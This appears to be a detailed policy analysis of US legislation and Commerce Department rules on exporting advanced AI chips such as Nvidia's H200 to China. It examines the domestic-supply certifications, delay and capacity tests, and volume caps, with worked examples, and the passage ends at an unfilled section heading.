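Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced H.R. 6875, the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, on December 18, 2025. The bill would mainly give Congress time to object to a license. At least 30 days before approving advanced chips for China or another country of concern, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and a set of certifications. Congress could stop the license by enacting a joint resolution.

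FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this to the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The power is limited in both cases, because the President can veto a joint resolution, and Congress has never blocked an arms sale with one.

The bill also contains a domestic supply test that is stricter than anything in the GAIN AI Act. BIS would have to certify that the license "will not adversely impact the availability" of advanced chips for United States persons. In the certification, BIS would also have to state that major components, such as HBM, are in sufficient supply to meet "the entirety of the demand" from Americans.

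Under H.R. 6875, the license for the 1,000 H200s in the warehouse would fail even though no American wanted them and the university's B200s were on schedule. With HBM sold out through 2026, BIS could not truthfully certify that there was enough for every American buyer. The shortage would block the license despite the H200s already containing all the memory they need.

The wording also doesn't specify a price, so "the entirety of the demand" is hard to determine. Americans would want far more H200s at $10,000 each than at $30,000. A workable version would have to count orders at current prices, or documented requests like those H.R. 5885 describes.

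The bill would also require BIS to certify that the license would not adversely affect the US lead over the buyer's country in installed computing power. Suppose the United States had 20 million H100-equivalents installed and China had 2 million, a ratio of 10 to 1. Exporting 100,000 H200s to China from a warehouse would raise China's total to 2.1 million and lower the ratio to about 9.5 to 1. Any export to China lowers the ratio somewhat unless American capacity grows because of it. Taken literally, this certification would rule out every license, including for chips that no American wanted. To issue any, BIS would have to read it as allowing small changes, and the bill does not specify how small.

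H.R. 6875 moves the burden of proof from the exporter to the government. The GAIN AI Act would have Nvidia certify its own order book, while H.R. 6875 would have BIS certify conditions across the whole market and give Congress the analysis behind its conclusions. Nvidia cannot see AMD's orders or a memory maker's production schedule. BIS could in principle collect information from all of these companies, but the bill does not require them to provide it.

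On the day it became law, H.R. 6875 would also have terminated every existing license for these exports and blocked new ones until two weeks after the administration gave Congress a national security strategy on chip exports.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Banks introduced a Senate version, *S. 4456* (2026), on April 30 with Warren and four other senators. According to FDD Action, that version also requires certification that exports would not reduce the chips available to American customers.

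### What the December 2026 defense bill contains

By July 2026, Sen. Jim Banks had put the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026), that version would prohibit exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. For less advanced chips, it would require Commerce to certify to Congress that exports would not "undermine U.S. supply or divert global foundry capacity".

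The phrase about foundries describes capacity displacement, and is an unusual case of a bill's sponsors using "divert" in the supply sense. Foundries, such as TSMC's, are factories that make chips for other companies. The memory makers are not foundries, so if the bill's text follows the summary closely, a shortage of HBM could count only under the broader words about US supply. H.R. 6875 avoids this gap by naming HBM.

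The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate version also included the Chip Security Act, with its location checks, and the Match Act, which would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The House-passed version contained nothing comparable, so the outcome again depended on negotiators, but this time Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections.

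On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the three bills, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The next day Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that the bills were set to be in the final package with "minimal changes". Both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have every year for more than half a century, and the President had to sign it.

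The final bill probably keeps a test of domestic supply, but negotiators had not released the text when Eastland wrote. The July version had such a test, and the reported changes concern other matters. The White House had added provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers, and negotiators had softened the Match Act's limits on servicing equipment. However, a certification is only a few lines in a long bill, so reporters might not mention its removal.

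Accounts of the ban's length also differ. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised AI OVERWATCH language as a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips to China, whereas Eastland gives a period of at least 18 months. The two accounts may describe different drafts. The length matters for supply diversion because, while the ban lasts, Blackwells could not lawfully be diverted from American buyers to China. The supply certification would then matter only for chips below the cutoff, chiefly the H200 and its equivalents, which Nvidia had already stopped shipping.

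If the reports are right, the package would address diversion in both senses. The Chip Security Act targets end-user diversion and would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring, while the certification in the AI OVERWATCH Act concerns supply diversion.

### Banks and Huang at the December hearing

Shortly after Scott approved the bills, his committee questioned Huang. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang set out three principles for American leadership in AI. One was that America "should always have access to the most advanced chips first" and to more of them than any other country.

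Banks pointed out that this sounded like his own bill from the year before. According to Eastland, he said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it, "and now you're saying you're for it?" He reminded Huang that he had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States, a comment Huang made to reporters at the Capitol in late 2025. Huang replied that he did not recall the comment and did not know the details of the GAIN AI Act.

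Huang's principle and Banks' bill overlap but are not the same. Under Huang's principle, "first" can refer to generations of chips: Americans get Rubin chips when they appear, and China gets an older model two years later. Nvidia's H200 sales fit that description. Under Banks' GAIN AI Act, "first" refers to the order in which customers are served, so a Chinese order for an old chip has to wait if an American customer is waiting for a comparable new one. The two readings would lead to the same decisions if old and new chips used different factories and memory. When both need the same factories and memory, a company can follow Huang's principle and still make American customers wait.

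### The argument over priority for American buyers

Nvidia and analysts at two Washington think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the American Action Forum, opposed the GAIN AI Act. One of the main objections is that a backlog test may amount to a ban, because a successful chip company nearly always has unfilled orders, especially during a boom. A company that had to clear its backlog to get a license would almost never qualify.

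The Senate amendment did not define a backlog, so a single unfilled order from a small company could have blocked a sale worth billions. The later bills answered part of this objection by counting only documented orders that will not be filled within standard lead times, and by requiring a buyer who exercises the right of first refusal to take material steps to complete the purchase within 15 business days. These rules would discourage rivals from placing sham orders to block a sale. But buyers in a shortage often order more than they need from several suppliers at once, and those orders are genuine on paper.

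The critics were right that the bill would work as a ban for the H200, but the sponsors would not necessarily see that as a defect. They stated openly in the amendment that the government's policy should be to deny licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or above, and the H200's is about 15,800. The right of first refusal makes more sense for weaker chips such as the H20, a reduced model that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

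Nvidia also argued in 2025 that the bill addressed a nonexistent problem, because the company never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. If that is right, most of the certification should have been easy to sign, since a company that is not delaying anyone can publish a notice, offer equal terms and state that it foresees no loss of American supply. However, Nvidia might fail the backlog clause without having taken a chip from anyone. Its objection is therefore a good reason to rewrite that clause to require a causal link to the export, as the 1979 Act did for scrap metal, but a weaker reason to oppose the other requirements.

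Supporters of priority for domestic buyers start from the chip shortage. FDD Action argues that demand for advanced computing is high and that American firms should not have to "wait in line behind customers in countries of concern". This argument is persuasive to the extent that exported chips and the chips American firms buy share production resources, and the supporters' summaries assume that they share a great deal.

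The other main objection is that lost sales help rivals. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman who opposes the chip measures in the defense bill, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that new restrictions would push buyers toward competitors such as Huawei. Huang made a similar case at the hearing, telling Senator Katie Britt that decoupling from China would "immediately concede" between 40% and 60% of the world, and that the United States would never be allowed to win it back (Alabama Public Radio, *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

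This concern has a precedent in June 1973, when the Nixon administration halted soybean exports because of a domestic shortage, relying on an earlier law with the same wording about scarce materials. The restrictions lasted only a few months, but buyers remembered them for much longer. Japan, a major customer, later helped finance soybean farming in Brazil, which became a leading competitor of American farmers. Brazil's soybean production was already growing before the embargo, so it is hard to know how much difference the embargo made.

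A shortage weakens the objection in the short run. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, refusing a Chinese order changes who buys the chip but leaves Nvidia's revenue roughly the same. Nvidia could still lose sales in the longer term, as Chinese developers learn to write software for Huawei's chips and have less reason to come back. Beijing has also restricted H200 imports itself, so priority rules are not the only barrier to Nvidia's sales in China.

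H.R. 6875 would require a strategy that includes the Director of National Intelligence's judgment on whether China would reduce its own chip production if it could buy American chips. BIS would also have to assess how each license would affect the US share of the global market. Congress could therefore receive a license with one analysis showing that the export would strengthen Nvidia's position abroad and another showing that Americans would wait longer for chips. The bill allows approval only if BIS can certify that the export would not harm American supply, so a gain in Nvidia's market share could not make up for a delay at home.

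## What does the January 2026 rule require exporters to certify about American supply?

Congress has not yet enacted a supply test for AI chips, so H200 sales to China depend on the one BIS wrote in January 2026. It is in paragraph (dd) of Supplement No. 2 to Part 748 of the EAR. The supplement lists the extra information applicants must give for particular goods. The first three of the certification's nine parts concern American supply, and the others deal mainly with the chips' users, security and testing.

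The rule covers only exports from the United States. Chips made abroad have to enter the country before they can qualify, the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026).

### Three tests in one certification

Part (i) requires a count of the units that have gone to commercial customers for use in the United States. The applicant must also report the chip's performance figures and explain any changes to them since launch. Part (ii) requires promises about delays to American orders and about foundry capacity. Part (iii) limits the total computing power of a chip's exports to half of what the same chip has supplied to American users.

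| | Whom it protects | Period | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay test, part (ii) | Customers in the United States who order any of the applicant's advanced-node chips for US end use | Existing and new orders, with no end date | When the orders would arrive if the export did not go ahead |
| Capacity test, part (ii) | End users in the United States of any company's chips made on a similar or more advanced process | None stated | What foundries would otherwise have made |
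| Volume cap, part (iii) | No particular customer | From the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application | Past US shipments of the same chip |

### The delay test

In the rule's preamble, which explains the regulation, BIS describes the delay test as a prediction that the export would not delay any American order. The regulation itself is closer to an ongoing promise, because the applicant certifies that American supplies are sufficient and that exports "will not be filled if doing so would result in any delay" to American orders.

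Suppose BIS licenses the Hangzhou retailer's 1,000 H200s in March, when no American customer is waiting for a chip. Nvidia ships 400 of them. In May the Ohio university orders 100 H200s, and the only ones left are the 600 that Nvidia set aside for Hangzhou. Under the regulation, Nvidia has to hold back chips for the university if shipping all 600 to Hangzhou would delay its order, whereas under the preamble's wording, Nvidia's March forecast simply turned out to be wrong. BIS licenses ordinarily last four years, so the difference could matter long after approval.

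The test covers orders for any of the applicant's "advanced-node integrated circuits". IFP points out that the EAR define this category by how the chips are made, regardless of their purpose. It includes logic chips made at 16/14 nanometers or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and dense memory such as HBM. An American who has ordered an Nvidia gaming card therefore has the same protection as one who has ordered a B200. However, the test covers only the applicant's products, so it does not protect a Google customer whose chips arrive late because of Nvidia's exports.

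The test is broader than two law firms' summaries of it. The regulation covers "existing or new orders" for "any" of the applicant's advanced-node products, but Covington (2026) describes the test as protecting orders for the exported chip, and ArentFox Schiff mentions only existing orders. On Covington's reading, an exporter could pass the test even if its H200 exports delayed the university's B200s. Covington's version may come from the regulation's opening phrase, which requires sufficient supplies "of the product", meaning the H200. That phrase fits the rest of the sentence badly, since a plentiful supply of H200s does not help a customer whose B200 is late because Nvidia has run out of HBM.

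BIS defines "sufficient supplies" only as the absence of delay. It does not specify whether chips that enter the United States only for testing before going to China count as U.S. supplies. If they did, an exporter could cite the Chinese customer's own shipment as evidence of American supply.

Read strictly, "any delay" means that one order arriving a day late could block a shipment. The rule qualifies this with "taking into account normal lead times", which can be read in two ways. Suppose a B200 normally takes five months to arrive and the university orders in June. Its chips would arrive in September if Nvidia turned Hangzhou down, or in November if it did not. If an order is late only after the normal lead time has passed, the export causes no delay, because the chips still arrive within five months. If the phrase merely recognizes that every order takes some time to fill, the export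 causes a two-month delay.

The first interpretation has the same weakness as the "standard lead time" in the later GAIN AI Act bills, because a shortage can make long waits normal. IFP suggests that BIS compare current lead times with those of the previous 24 months. That would help with a sudden shortage, but supply was already short for much of the 24 months before a late-2026 application.

### The capacity test

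The capacity test concerns foundry capacity that "would otherwise be used" to make any company's chips for American end users on a "similar node" (generation of manufacturing process) or a more advanced one. The H200 uses a version of TSMC's 4-nanometer process, and IFP reports that TSMC's Arizona factory makes both Apple chips and Blackwells on related versions. The test therefore probably covers phone processors for American buyers, although BIS does not define "similar".

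The words "would otherwise" require a comparison with what the factory would have done without the export. If TSMC would have left the production line idle, or used it for a customer in Germany, making H200s for China would not take capacity from American users.

BIS does not define "diverted" either. The word could cover only capacity moved from an American order to a Chinese one, or it could cover any export that leaves American users with less. Suppose Nvidia outbids Google for new production slots at TSMC and uses them for the Hangzhou order. Nobody has canceled an American order, but Google would have used the slots for its own chips. The phrase "would otherwise be used" favors counting this as diversion, because it refers to where the capacity would have gone, not who had reserved it.

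The test is also worded in the future tense, requiring that capacity "will not be diverted". A company that makes chips before applying for a license could therefore argue that the license will not divert any capacity, because production is already finished. Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s between early January and early March 2026, according to IFP, which argues that reviewers should still assess chips made after the January rule for capacity diversion. That is the better policy, because exempting those chips would reward companies for starting production before they apply.

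A smaller gap is that the test refers to chips made "for exports to China", whereas the volume cap names both China and Macau. The EAR treat Macau as a separate destination, so capacity used for a Macau order might fall outside the test.

### How BIS's other descriptions differ

The rule's one-paragraph summary refers to foundry capacity for "similar or more advanced products", but the regulation refers to a similar node. An iPhone processor and an H200 can be made on similar nodes, but few people would call them similar products. Under the summary's wording, an exporter could argue that delays to phone chips don't matter.

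Elsewhere in the preamble, BIS explains that the conditions should prevent effects on foundry capacity "that would be detrimental to U.S. national security interests". This suggests a threshold that the regulation does not state. A month's delay to a cloud company's Blackwell chips might meet it, but the same delay to game consoles probably would not.

In its press release, BIS told applicants to show that exports would not reduce production capacity "currently available to U.S. customers", which is a different test from the regulation's. Suppose TSMC opens a new production line in 2027 and uses it to make H200s for China, though it would otherwise have made Blackwells for American data centers. The export passes the press release's test because the capacity available to Americans in January 2026 is unchanged, but it fails the regulation's test because American users would have had the new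 line's output. The reverse can happen if TSMC has an idle line that American customers could book but don't want. Using it for China reduces the capacity available to them without diverting anything they would have used.

The text of the regulation binds applicants. A court might use the preamble to interpret unclear words, but the press release has little legal weight.

### Whether "foundry capacity" includes memory and packaging

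The capacity test mentions only foundries, so it may leave out HBM, whose makers are not foundries. The similar phrase in the summary of the Senate's defense bill may leave out HBM for the same reason.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also treats "foundries" and "Outsourced Semiconductor Assembly and Test" (OSAT) companies, which package chips, as separate groups. TSMC is a foundry that also packages chips, so its CoWoS lines could count as foundry capacity. But industry sources told IFP that Amkor, an American OSAT, was packaging most of the H200s for China. On a narrow reading, Amkor's packaging lines would be outside the test even though they do the same work as TSMC's.

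A reviewer could conclude that BIS meant all the capacity needed to make an advanced chip, including memory. The press release refers to "semiconductor production capacity", which plainly covers memory, and the EAR's definition of advanced-node integrated circuits includes HBM. IFP's method for assessing diversion also treats logic wafers, HBM and packaging as shared inputs. But the regulation uses the specific word "foundry", and BIS could have written "semiconductor production" there, as it did in the press release.

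The dispute matters most when a memory shortage affects a company other than the applicant. If Nvidia's H200s use HBM that would have gone into its own B200s, the delay test protects the American customers waiting for B200s, whatever "foundry capacity" means. If that memory would have gone into Google's chips, the delay test does not apply, and the capacity test helps only if it covers HBM. TSMC's wafers are also in short supply, so a new H200 order might fail the capacity test anyway. But if wafers became plentiful while memory stayed scarce, Nvidia could leave Google short of HBM and still truthfully certify, on the narrow reading, that it had not diverted foundry capacity.

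### Which American customers count

The delay test protects "customers in the United States for end use in the United States". It covers a German carmaker that buys chips for a laboratory in South Carolina, but not an American cloud company that buys them for a data center in Norway. The GAIN AI Act would have protected the cloud company's order.

Remote use makes the boundary less clear. If the Ohio university rents chips in the Norwegian data center, its researchers are using them from the United States. IFP suggests that chips abroad may qualify if they serve American users this way. The capacity test is easier to read this way because it refers to "end users in the United States", without mentioning where the customer takes delivery. BIS's November 2026 rule also gives this reading some support, because it treats a Chinese company's remote use of chips abroad as an end use that can require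 a license. Applying the same idea here would protect a large part of American companies' overseas capacity. However, an exporter could reply that BIS wrote "end use in the United States" specifically to exclude that capacity.

### The volume cap

The volume cap limits a chip's total exports to China and Macau to 50% of the total shipped to customers in the United States for US end use since the chip went on sale there. Both totals are of computing power, measured in TPP.

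IFP estimated what this allows for the H200. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. IFP assumed that about half were H200s, and its result corresponds to 2.1 million of them. It also assumed that 75% of those went to users in the United States:

2.1 million × 0.75 = 1.575 million H200s used in the United States

1.575 million × 0.5 = 787,500 H200s that Nvidia could export

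Measuring by TPP gives the same cap. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, so the American chips have a combined TPP of about 25 billion. The cap is half of that, about 12.5 billion, or 787,500 H200s.

The estimate depends on two assumptions because Nvidia does not publish sales by model and country. The cap would be about 970,000 chips if H200s were 60% of the 4.3 million, and about 645,000 if they were 40%. IFP calculated a cap of about 29,600 chips for AMD's MI325X. It estimated a combined limit for both models of between 817,000 and one million, allowing for higher American sales than it had assumed. The roughly 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS licensed between December 2025 and May 2026 fall within that range.

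The calculation is harder for chips that pass through several companies. Many of Nvidia's chips go to server makers, some of them in Taiwan, before reaching an American data center. The rule does not specify whether these count as shipments to customers in the United States. Excluding them could lower the H200 cap considerably.

Lawyers also disagree about what the cap compares. According to Morgan Lewis, exporters may measure it in units or in computing performance. The two methods give the same answer if all the chips are identical, as they were in the H200 calculation. The regulation requires a comparison with "the same advanced computing commodities", which rules out the comparison with AI commodities generally that ArentFox Schiff describes. That broader comparison would make the cap much looser. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200, so every 100,000 B200s installed in the United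 States would allow Nvidia to export about 114,000 more H200s.

Covington applies the cap to chips exported "under the license". If each license had its own cap, a company could export 787,500 H200s under one license and the same number under the next. The regulation refers to the total exported to China or Macau, so past exports should count, but it does not specify how to count licensed chips that have not yet shipped. Two distributors could apply at the same time for 500,000 H200s each, and each could show that its sale fits under the cap. BIS would have to add the applications together to see that they exceed it.

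The cap does not depend on whether an American customer wants a chip today. Like FEMA's 80% threshold for masks, it can be checked from sales records but does not show whether a particular export leaves anyone short. The Hangzhou retailer's 1,000 H200s would use about 0.13% of the cap, but the sale would still fail the delay test if Nvidia had to make them with HBM set aside for the university's B200s. It could also fail the capacity test if TSMC used wafer capacity that would have gone into chips for Americans.

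In 2026, the H200's cap is large because Americans bought so many H200s in earlier years, but new H200s compete for factory capacity with the newer chips that Americans now want. The cap is also unlikely to grow much. IFP reports that recorded combined sales of H100s and H200s had fallen to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all of those had been H200s and three-quarters had gone to American users, they would have raised the cap by only about 8,600 chips.

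An export can also exceed the cap without harming any American customer. If Nvidia had 900,000 unsold H200s that no American wanted at any price Nvidia would accept, shipping them all to China would exceed IFP's estimate of the cap but pass the delay test. The cap makes more sense as a limit on China's computing power. In the preamble, BIS says one purpose of the conditions is to keep a destination's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

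The cap also discourages companies from designing chips only for China. Each model's cap is half the quantity Americans have bought, so a model with no American buyers would have a cap of zero.

### Who checks the certification

The exporter must make the supply certification itself and provide "necessary supporting data", but BIS does not list what the data should include. Morgan Lewis expects companies to need written assurances or analyses about foundry capacity, backed by production forecasts and records of how fully factories are running. Nvidia knows its own orders but cannot see what TSMC would have made for Google. IFP notes that the rule places the burden of proof on the applicant, not its suppliers.

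BIS states that it "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of certifications by any methods it considers appropriate. BIS could therefore question TSMC or a memory maker, but the rule does not require it to do so for any application. The rule requires independent review of the chips' technical performance but not of the claims about supply. Before export, an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must confirm that samples from each shipment match the specifications in the application.

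An applicant qualifies for case-by-case review if it commits to submit the certification before export. BIS could therefore approve a license based on that commitment and not receive the evidence about American orders until months later, when the factory may already have made the chips.

### The penalty for a false certification

The January rule sets no penalties of its own, so the general penalties in the Export Control Reform Act apply. A civil penalty can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At the $27,000 that Chinese buyers were reportedly paying for an H200, the Hangzhou order would be worth $27 million and the maximum civil penalty would be $54 million. BIS can also revoke licenses and bar a company from exporting. For a willful violation, a court can impose a criminal fine of up to $1 million and sentence an individual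 to up to 20 years in prison.

Part 764 of the EAR also treats certifications as continuing, so a company must notify BIS if it learns that a material fact has changed. If Nvidia certified in March that it had enough HBM for every American order and then lost a supplier in June, it could not keep shipping on the basis of the March certification.

ArentFox Schiff expects applications from exporters with the "courage and wherewithal to apply", but the legal risk varies a great deal between the tests. BIS could check invoices to show that a company had misreported its American sales. It would be much harder for BIS to prove that a certification about foundry capacity was false, because it would have to establish what TSMC would have made instead. Vague terms such as "normal lead times" also help the exporter, since a company can defend a certification that was true on a reasonable interpretation.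 The supporting data may therefore carry more legal risk than the certification itself. If Nvidia concealed a late B200 order, for example, BIS could penalize the concealment without proving that the Hangzhou sale caused the delay.

### Changes since January

The supply provisions had not changed by late August 2026. The codified text in BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still had the same three parts, and BIS had not defined the disputed terms.

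BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access amended Part 748 and other parts of the EAR, but BIS's summary of the rule lists no changes to do with American supply. Two legal commentaries, Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), list the same main changes. A major revision of the supply tests would probably have appeared in at least one of these summaries, though a small wording change might not.

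## When does exporting existing stock deprive an American customer?

The January rule contains no method for deciding whether an export from stock has deprived an American customer of a chip. In March 2026, IFP proposed counting such an export as diversion if at least one US customer would buy the chips at the price offered to the Chinese buyer.

Unlike the rule's delay test, IFP's test covers Americans who would buy at the export price but have not ordered, perhaps because the exporter quotes them a higher price. IFP's general definition combines willingness to buy with delay, describing exports that use up stock Americans "would otherwise purchase, delaying US orders". But a customer who never ordered has no order to delay, and IFP relies on willingness to buy when it applies the definition.

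The exporter sets the price, which affects whether Americans place orders. If Nvidia sells H200s to Hangzhou for $27,000 and charges Americans $32,000, an American customer willing to pay only $28,000 won't place an order. Nvidia can then truthfully certify that the export delays no American orders.

### Three tests for the same warehouse

Suppose Nvidia has 1,000 H200s in a warehouse and offers them to Americans at $32,000 each. The Hangzhou retailer wants 800 of them, and Nvidia has no plans to make more. Four American buyers are interested.

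| Buyer | Chips wanted | Most it would pay per chip | Has it ordered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital in Minnesota | 50 | $34,000 | Yes, at $32,000 |
| University in Ohio | 100 | $28,000 | No |
| Software company in Texas | 200 | $25,000 | No |
| Cloud company in Virginia | 500 | $18,000 | No |

Besides the order-delay test and the one-buyer test, an agency could compare quantities. It would subtract the number of chips that remain after the export from the total number Americans want at the export price, and count only the shortfall as diversion.

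| Proposed export | Order-delay test | One-buyer test | Total-quantity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 chips at $32,000 | No diversion: 200 chips remain and the hospital needs 50 | No diversion: only the hospital would pay that much, and it gets its chips | No diversion: Americans want 50 |
| 800 chips at $27,000 | No diversion, for the same reason | Diversion: the university would pay $27,000 | No diversion: Americans want 150 and 200 remain |
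| 800 chips at $24,000 | No diversion, for the same reason | Diversion: the university and the software company would pay $24,000 | Diversion of 150 chips: Americans want 350 and 200 remain |
| 1,000 chips at $27,000 | Diversion: the hospital's order goes unfilled | Diversion | Diversion of 150 chips |

The total-quantity test depends on Nvidia offering the remaining chips at the export price. If Nvidia exports 800 chips at $27,000 each but insists on $32,000 from American buyers, the university does not get its chips even though 150 H200s remain unsold.

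All three tests also leave out what Nvidia would do if BIS refused the license. With only one order for 50 chips, it might cut its price. Nvidia would bring in $4.2 million by selling to the hospital and the university at $28,000 a chip, $8.75 million by selling to those two and the software company at $25,000, and $15.3 million by selling to all four customers at $18,000. If it chose the last option, Americans would get 850 chips, so exporting 800 would deprive them of 650. But Nvidia might keep the price high to avoid drawing customers away from Blackwells, and then refusing the license would get Americans no more chips. IFP's choice of the export price avoids this guesswork, since an agency can read that price in the sales contract.

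### The H200 evidence in March 2026

Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. IFP added the 250,000 made in early 2026 to estimate a maximum stock of 950,000. It noted that the true figure might be lower, because it would be odd for Nvidia to keep making H200s if it already had that many.

By then, recorded worldwide sales of H100s and H200s together had fallen from a peak of 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later and 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. At 23,000 a quarter, 700,000 chips would take more than seven years to sell. Meanwhile, customers were waiting for about 3.6 million Blackwells. IFP treated the worldwide decline as a sign of weak American demand because most AI chips go to the United States.

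The rental market, however, suggested that H200s were scarce. The median advertised price of renting one, across 28 cloud providers, rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, although rental prices normally fall as a chip ages. In February 2026, Nvidia executives said that even Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, were sold out in the cloud.

Chinese buyers had reportedly been offered H200s at about $27,000 each, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets. However, industry sources told IFP that some customers could get them for $17,000 to $19,000. The Chinese price was therefore lower than what a small laboratory might pay but higher than what a large cloud company might pay.

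IFP found only "weak public evidence" of depletion at current prices. Low sales show that few customers wanted H200s at Nvidia's asking prices, but not how many Americans would have bought them at $27,000. If a large cloud company could already buy H200s for $18,000 and did not, that would be good evidence that it did not want them. Only Nvidia and its customers know how often this happened, so IFP wanted BIS to collect private order and price data.

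Read literally, though, IFP's test is so easy that the public evidence nearly meets it, since anyone in the United States who paid $30,000 for an H200 that winter would also have paid $27,000. IFP's caution makes more sense if the test requires a buyer who actually goes without chips, or if nobody bought at the prices listed online.

### Why unsold chips and busy rented chips can coexist

An H200 in a data center already has a server, a network connection, electricity and cooling. Its owner makes money by renting it out at any price above the running costs, so it can stay busy for years after better chips appear. The buyer of an H200 from a warehouse must supply all of these, using room and power that could have gone to a newer chip.

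Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000. A data center with 7 megawatts available for chips could run 10,000 H200s or 7,000 B200s. Together, the B200s would perform about 59% more 8-bit operations per second, because each is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200. On its August *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia advertised a further 30-fold gain in work done per megawatt from the last Blackwells to Vera Rubin. That is a sales claim, but it helps explain why a buyer short of electricity might wait for Rubin chips even if H200s were available immediately.

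A company that buys an H200 also takes the risk that the chip will lose much of its value by 2029, which a startup renting one for a month does not have to consider.

These reasons may not fully explain the unsold stock. An H200 rented at $4.00 for every hour of a year would bring in about $35,000, more than it cost to buy. This overstates the return, because the purchase price leaves out the server, building and electricity, and advertised rents are higher than what customers pay. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 for the H100 in mid-October 2026, 29% above the transaction rate. Even so, the apparent return is large enough to suggest that weak demand was not the only reason H200 sales were low. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, the company cited power and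 financing among the industry's constraints. Nvidia may also have been steering customers toward Blackwells or saving H200s for China.

High rents therefore make it plausible, but don't prove, that an American with spare electricity and an older building would have wanted to buy an H200 from the warehouse. Under IFP's test, one such buyer is enough.

### H200 prices since March

IFP published its study on March 27, when rents were probably close to their low for the year. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian article on rental data from the firm Ornn, rents for most AI chips fell in the first quarter, and those for the H100 and B200 dropped to about 23% below their January level. H200 rents jumped in late May, fell by about 25% and then rose again into October.

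By late October, rents were 160% higher than in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's use of the same data. The Russian article gives the rise as 143%, a figure Asianet Newsable describes as the largest gap between actual rents and what normal depreciation would predict. The cloud provider Nebius raised its H200 price from $4.50 to $5.40 an hour on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. A year of continuous rental at the new rate would cost about $47,000.

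Prices rose even further in China. Sen, in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*, cites a Reuters report that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in late October, roughly triple the price a year earlier. That is about $112,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that this was a quote, not a confirmed sale, and gives a firmer figure from a university's October 21 procurement record, which listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $66,000) each. Beijing's import restrictions had made H200s scarce on the mainland, so these prices do not show what Nvidia was charging.

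The American data suggest that depletion is more likely for H200s exported after May than for those exported before. Nvidia reported in August that every cloud it supplies was fully using its chips, and that it expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of its 2028 fiscal year. It also reported that H200 sales to China had made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data center revenue in the previous quarter, or fewer than about 33,000 chips at $27,000 each. The $2.4 billion of sales in the following quarter would be about 89,000 chips at the same price. However, Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not report how much of this came from H200s rather than other licensed Hopper products.

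There is still no public record of Americans trying to buy new H200s and failing. It may now be impossible to buy one from Nvidia. After the company stopped shipping to China in November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told CNBC that it no longer shipped H200s anywhere, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*. She could have meant that none were left or that Nvidia had stopped selling them. If none were left, Americans who wanted one would have to find a reseller while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong.

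### Whether one buyer should be enough

A strict one-buyer rule would block nearly every export priced below what Americans pay. If 500 organizations in the United States might use an H200, and each independently has only a 1% chance of wanting one at the export price, the chance that at least one wants one is above 99%. An order for 100,000 chips could then fail because one laboratory wanted a single card.

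The main argument for the rule is that the exporter can easily fix the problem. In the example, Nvidia could sell the university its 100 chips at $27,000 and then ship 800 to Hangzhou. The rule works if the agency responds to an unserved buyer by requiring a matching offer, much like the right of first refusal in the GAIN AI Act, but it works badly if the agency refuses the whole license.

A matching offer also makes the evidence more reliable. Anyone can tell BIS they would pay $27,000, and a competitor of Nvidia's might have reason to say so without meaning it, but a buyer who has to pay a deposit within a few weeks is less likely to exaggerate. Once Nvidia has made the offer and buyers have accepted, the total-quantity test gives the number of chips that should stay in the country.

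This approach protects only Americans who will match the foreign price. If Nvidia had charged Chinese buyers $60,000 for an H200 in October, it could have exported the chips because no American would have paid as much, even with American rents at their highest of the year. That result is sensible if the aim is to give Americans priority at a given price, but an agency that wanted American laboratories to have cheap chips would need a different policy.

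### When a lower price abroad counts as diversion

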